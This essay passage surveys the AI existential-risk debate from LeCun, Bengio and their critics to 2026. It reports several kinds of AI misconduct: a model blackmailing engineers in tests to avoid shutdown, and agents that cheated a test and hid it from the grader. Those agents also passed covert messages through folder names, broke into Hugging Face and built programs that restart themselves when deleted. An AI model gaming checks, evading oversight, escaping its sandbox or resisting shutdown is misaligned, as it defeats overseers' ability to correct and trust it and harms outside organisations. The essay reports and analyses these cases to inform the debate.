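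Mathematics and software are large exceptions, but they show how LeCun could watch the same progress as Bengio without changing his mind. ChatGPT made Bengio think human-level AI was close. LeCun thinks machines need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what will happen around them, so better language models don't bring the danger much closer in his view. (He also has a commercial interest in this opinion, since his company depends on the alternative.)

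*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), examined LeCun's reasoning as part of a larger study. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, and paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

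In his episode, LeCun argued that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative AI systems the way spam filters block junk mail, and that countermeasures had followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy argued in another episode that there is no second chance after extinction. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether people could recover from the failures that came before it.

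The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that nobody has a credible near-term route to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. LeCun had used both in the 2010s. Koçak and colleagues stress that they studied only what speakers said, which may differ from why they believe it. Even so, the two sides' conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk. If the optimists had mostly been answering the film scenario, their arguments should have failed to address the pessimists' claims far more often.

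#### Should AI have goals?

In 2026 LeCun and Bengio disagreed over whether AI systems should have goals at all. Bengio thinks they should not, at least at their core. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world without pursuing objectives of its own. He had become worried for technical reasons, and he told Goldman that this technical work had raised his optimism "by a big margin".

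LeCun has long held that an autonomous machine needs built-in drives, and that engineers should put the safeguards into its objective. In the power-plant example, LeCun's engineers would make the controller's objective account for pollution. A system like Bengio's would only show the operators that people get a net value of 0 at a fuel rate of 100 and 250 at a rate of 50. The operators would set the valve themselves.

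Bengio's proposal removes the machine's reason to protect its own goal, but other people could still turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio himself pointed out in 2023 that a program called AutoGPT easily turned a chatbot into a system that pursued goals on the internet. LeCun's machine would still act on its own, which makes it useful but means its designers must get its objective right. Neither proposal depends on whether machines are conscious, and both men treat a machine's goals as something to design carefully.

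### From "science fiction" to "distraction"

Before ChatGPT, some critics were already complaining that talk of extinction draws attention away from real problems. LeCun and Zador did so in 2019. In 2020 a humanities scholar told Chubb and colleagues that Tegmark and Bostrom's "wonderful stories" about superintelligence had made the subject easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

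The complaint became much more prominent in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who worked on discrimination and other existing harms objected that the letter put speculative risks first. Some called such warnings "criti-hype", a word for criticism that repeats the industry's exaggerated claims. In 2014 researchers had blamed outsiders and the press for hype, but some critics now saw the extinction warnings as advertising for AI, because the warnings implied that the product was very powerful.

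The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings a huge distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and worker exploitation. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A British House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that this concern reflects the priorities of rich countries, and that misinformation campaigns have already harmed people in Kenya and elsewhere.

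In response to the extinction statement, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, set out the objection in detail in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They opened by calling the rise of a superintelligence "a well-known Hollywood plotline", but their argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Although they granted that extinction was possible, they argued that making its prevention a global priority would take effort away from reducing harms that are already happening, because governments can pass only so many laws, and funders and researchers can deal with only so many problems. The two aims could also conflict. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also protect large companies from competition and make models harder to inspect.

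Richards and colleagues also thought people would have time to change their priorities. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a machine would need them until the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, ran itself. Each step towards that would be a visible "checkpoint". This argument is better than a remark about Skynet because it identifies conditions that anyone can watch for. It is less reassuring about a machine that persuades people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues raised that case themselves, and answered that work on today's scams and misinformation was the best preparation for it.

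Three of these researchers belonged to Mila, the institute in Montreal where Krueger had earned his doctorate under one of Bengio's colleagues. Bengio's answer to the objection was that nobody has to choose. He told Lovely that the regulations he wanted would cover disinformation, cyberattacks and human rights abuses as well as loss of control. Constantin notes that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act similarly lists both cyberattacks and problems of controlling AI. Bristow and colleagues found that both camps support many of the same policies. But the objection was about effort, and listing two dangers in a law doesn't guarantee equal effort on both.

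Critics still thought researchers focused too much on future dangers and too little on present harms. In a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego in late 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether researchers were having the wrong nightmares about AI. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that Tufekci said she kept hearing about mass unemployment and human extinction but hardly ever about problems such as chatbot addiction. The journalist Alex Reisner noticed that Bengio warned at the conference about future AI influencing public opinion but didn't mention the fake videos already doing so.

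#### Testing the distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection. In three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the dangers of AI. If the extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the first group should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

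| Effect of reading about extinction | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only the lower impact rating in the second study pointed to distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants worried more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

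This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it doesn't settle the argument about limited time and money, because nobody in these experiments had to divide a budget. A parliamentary committee that can hold ten hearings a year and devotes three to extinction has seven left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as before. The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas Bender and the editors of Nature were objecting to months of coverage.

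### The resignation post and the charge of marketing

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Forlini (2026) reported two days later that Coxon's post had over 150 million views.

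Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported the odds that other well-known people had given, including Hinton's 10–20%. It also explained how AI could threaten humanity, which newspapers had seldom done in 2014. It said an autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Within weeks, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* put the question to a national television audience.

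Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales technique. Axios noted that some saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from selling its shares to the public. Ng had been making a similar charge for years. He told the Senate forum in 2023 that large companies exaggerated the dangers to obtain regulations that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, and in 2024 he added that some entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers to interest investors. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave AI doomsday a "0% chance" and said the people warning of it must have "ulterior reasons". One could suspect Huang's motives in the same way, since a slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

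The computer scientist Cal Newport made the charge in *Dear AI Companies* by imagining Ford publishing a report that said its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. Nobody would accept that from Ford, and the comparison shows a conflict between what AI companies say and what they do, whatever their motives. According to Bengio, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic answer that they have to stay at the front of the field to do any good. He suspects they believe this partly because it makes their work seem beneficial.

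Gary Marcus, who had discussed robots opening doorknobs in 2018, accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that many people at AI companies sincerely believed in the danger. But he argued that ten years of warnings had made the companies richer, because investors put in more money each time somebody said AI could kill everyone. He also complained that nobody had explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine with a motive would kill every human. This second complaint is a real objection to the extinction odds, because a machine that people could not correct might do enormous damage and still leave survivors.

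Several replies have been made to the charge of marketing. Coxon wrote that the belief was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives toned down their fears in the press to sound sensible. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July 2026 to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. People who only wanted to sell more AI would be unlikely to ask for this. Another Fortune (2026) article, published a day earlier, put the number above 1,300. Hinton gave up his job before he spoke out, and Bengio works for a university and a non-profit. Constantin wrote that her outlet had looked into the wave of posts after Coxon's and found imitation rather than coordination.

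The critics also disagree with each other. Ng said companies were stoking the fears for publicity, but LeCun called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right if the warnings attract investors and frighten everyone else. Newport has moved towards Marcus's view of the companies' motive. In September Newport called superintelligence a fairy tale but also wrote of the companies' "ideological commitments" to it, which implies that they believe what they say.

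Some critics now accuse the AI industry of marketing, where earlier critics complained about the media. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed on the public. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of its future. Etzioni argued almost the reverse in 2018, citing AI scientists as the people to trust.

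#### Fiction on both sides

References to films have outlasted these changes, but people worried about AI risk now use them too. In 2025 Bengio compared the behaviour of real AI systems to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. By then Anthropic had reported that its model Claude, in some test scenarios, tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. HAL, the film's computer, is closer to the alignment argument than Skynet is.

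Coxon told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction", meaning that it was real and dangerous. The Daily Wire quoted the interview while accusing him and others of hysteria. A week later, Ng used nearly the same words to mean that the danger was imaginary. Twelve years after the first headlines, the pictures had changed less than the people giving the warnings. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), for example, took both the title and the picture for *AI's "No Fate" Future* from *Terminator 2*, though he thought nobody knew whether AI would end humanity.

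### After the break-ins

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. The largest case began in July, when OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software flaws to find a secret code. An article in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and built programs that restarted themselves when deleted.

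Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept going to learn how the test was graded, so that they could hide the cheating from a check that the grader didn't perform. Their behaviour fits both halves of the alignment argument on a small scale. They pursued a passing grade instead of the honest work their designers wanted, and they obstructed people who might have corrected them. They had no robot bodies, and the article's explanation doesn't require them to hate anyone.

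The case also supports the engineers who expect ordinary precautions to work. According to The Batch, a skilled human could have found the same flaws, and OpenAI said that monitors of the agents' reasoning, which it had not used on these tests, would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. People stopped the agents, and Anthropic responded to the year's incidents by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

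Ng's own wording didn't change. His September remarks about science fiction came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and in his letter at the top of the Halloween issue he wrote that fear-mongering had long been a way to get publicity. But the unsigned article below it went further than he did, saying that the agents had recognised the break-in as "out of bounds and unethical and forged ahead anyway". It recommended better engineering and safety practices instead of a pause, much as LeCun would, but it treated AI systems that act against their developers' wishes as a present problem. In keeping with the Halloween theme, it compared these systems to zombies.

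LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun has ‘zero concerns’ about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called the break-ins "totally preventable". This is consistent with his 2016 claim that a takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes. In 2026, engineers at a leading AI company made several such mistakes. The damage was limited, so LeCun can still say that people notice them in time, but it is now harder to argue that competent people won't make them.

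LeCun also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He meant to reassure people that the machines had not rebelled. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. If they did so because it served their assigned task, he was describing the danger that Russell had compared to the story of King Midas.
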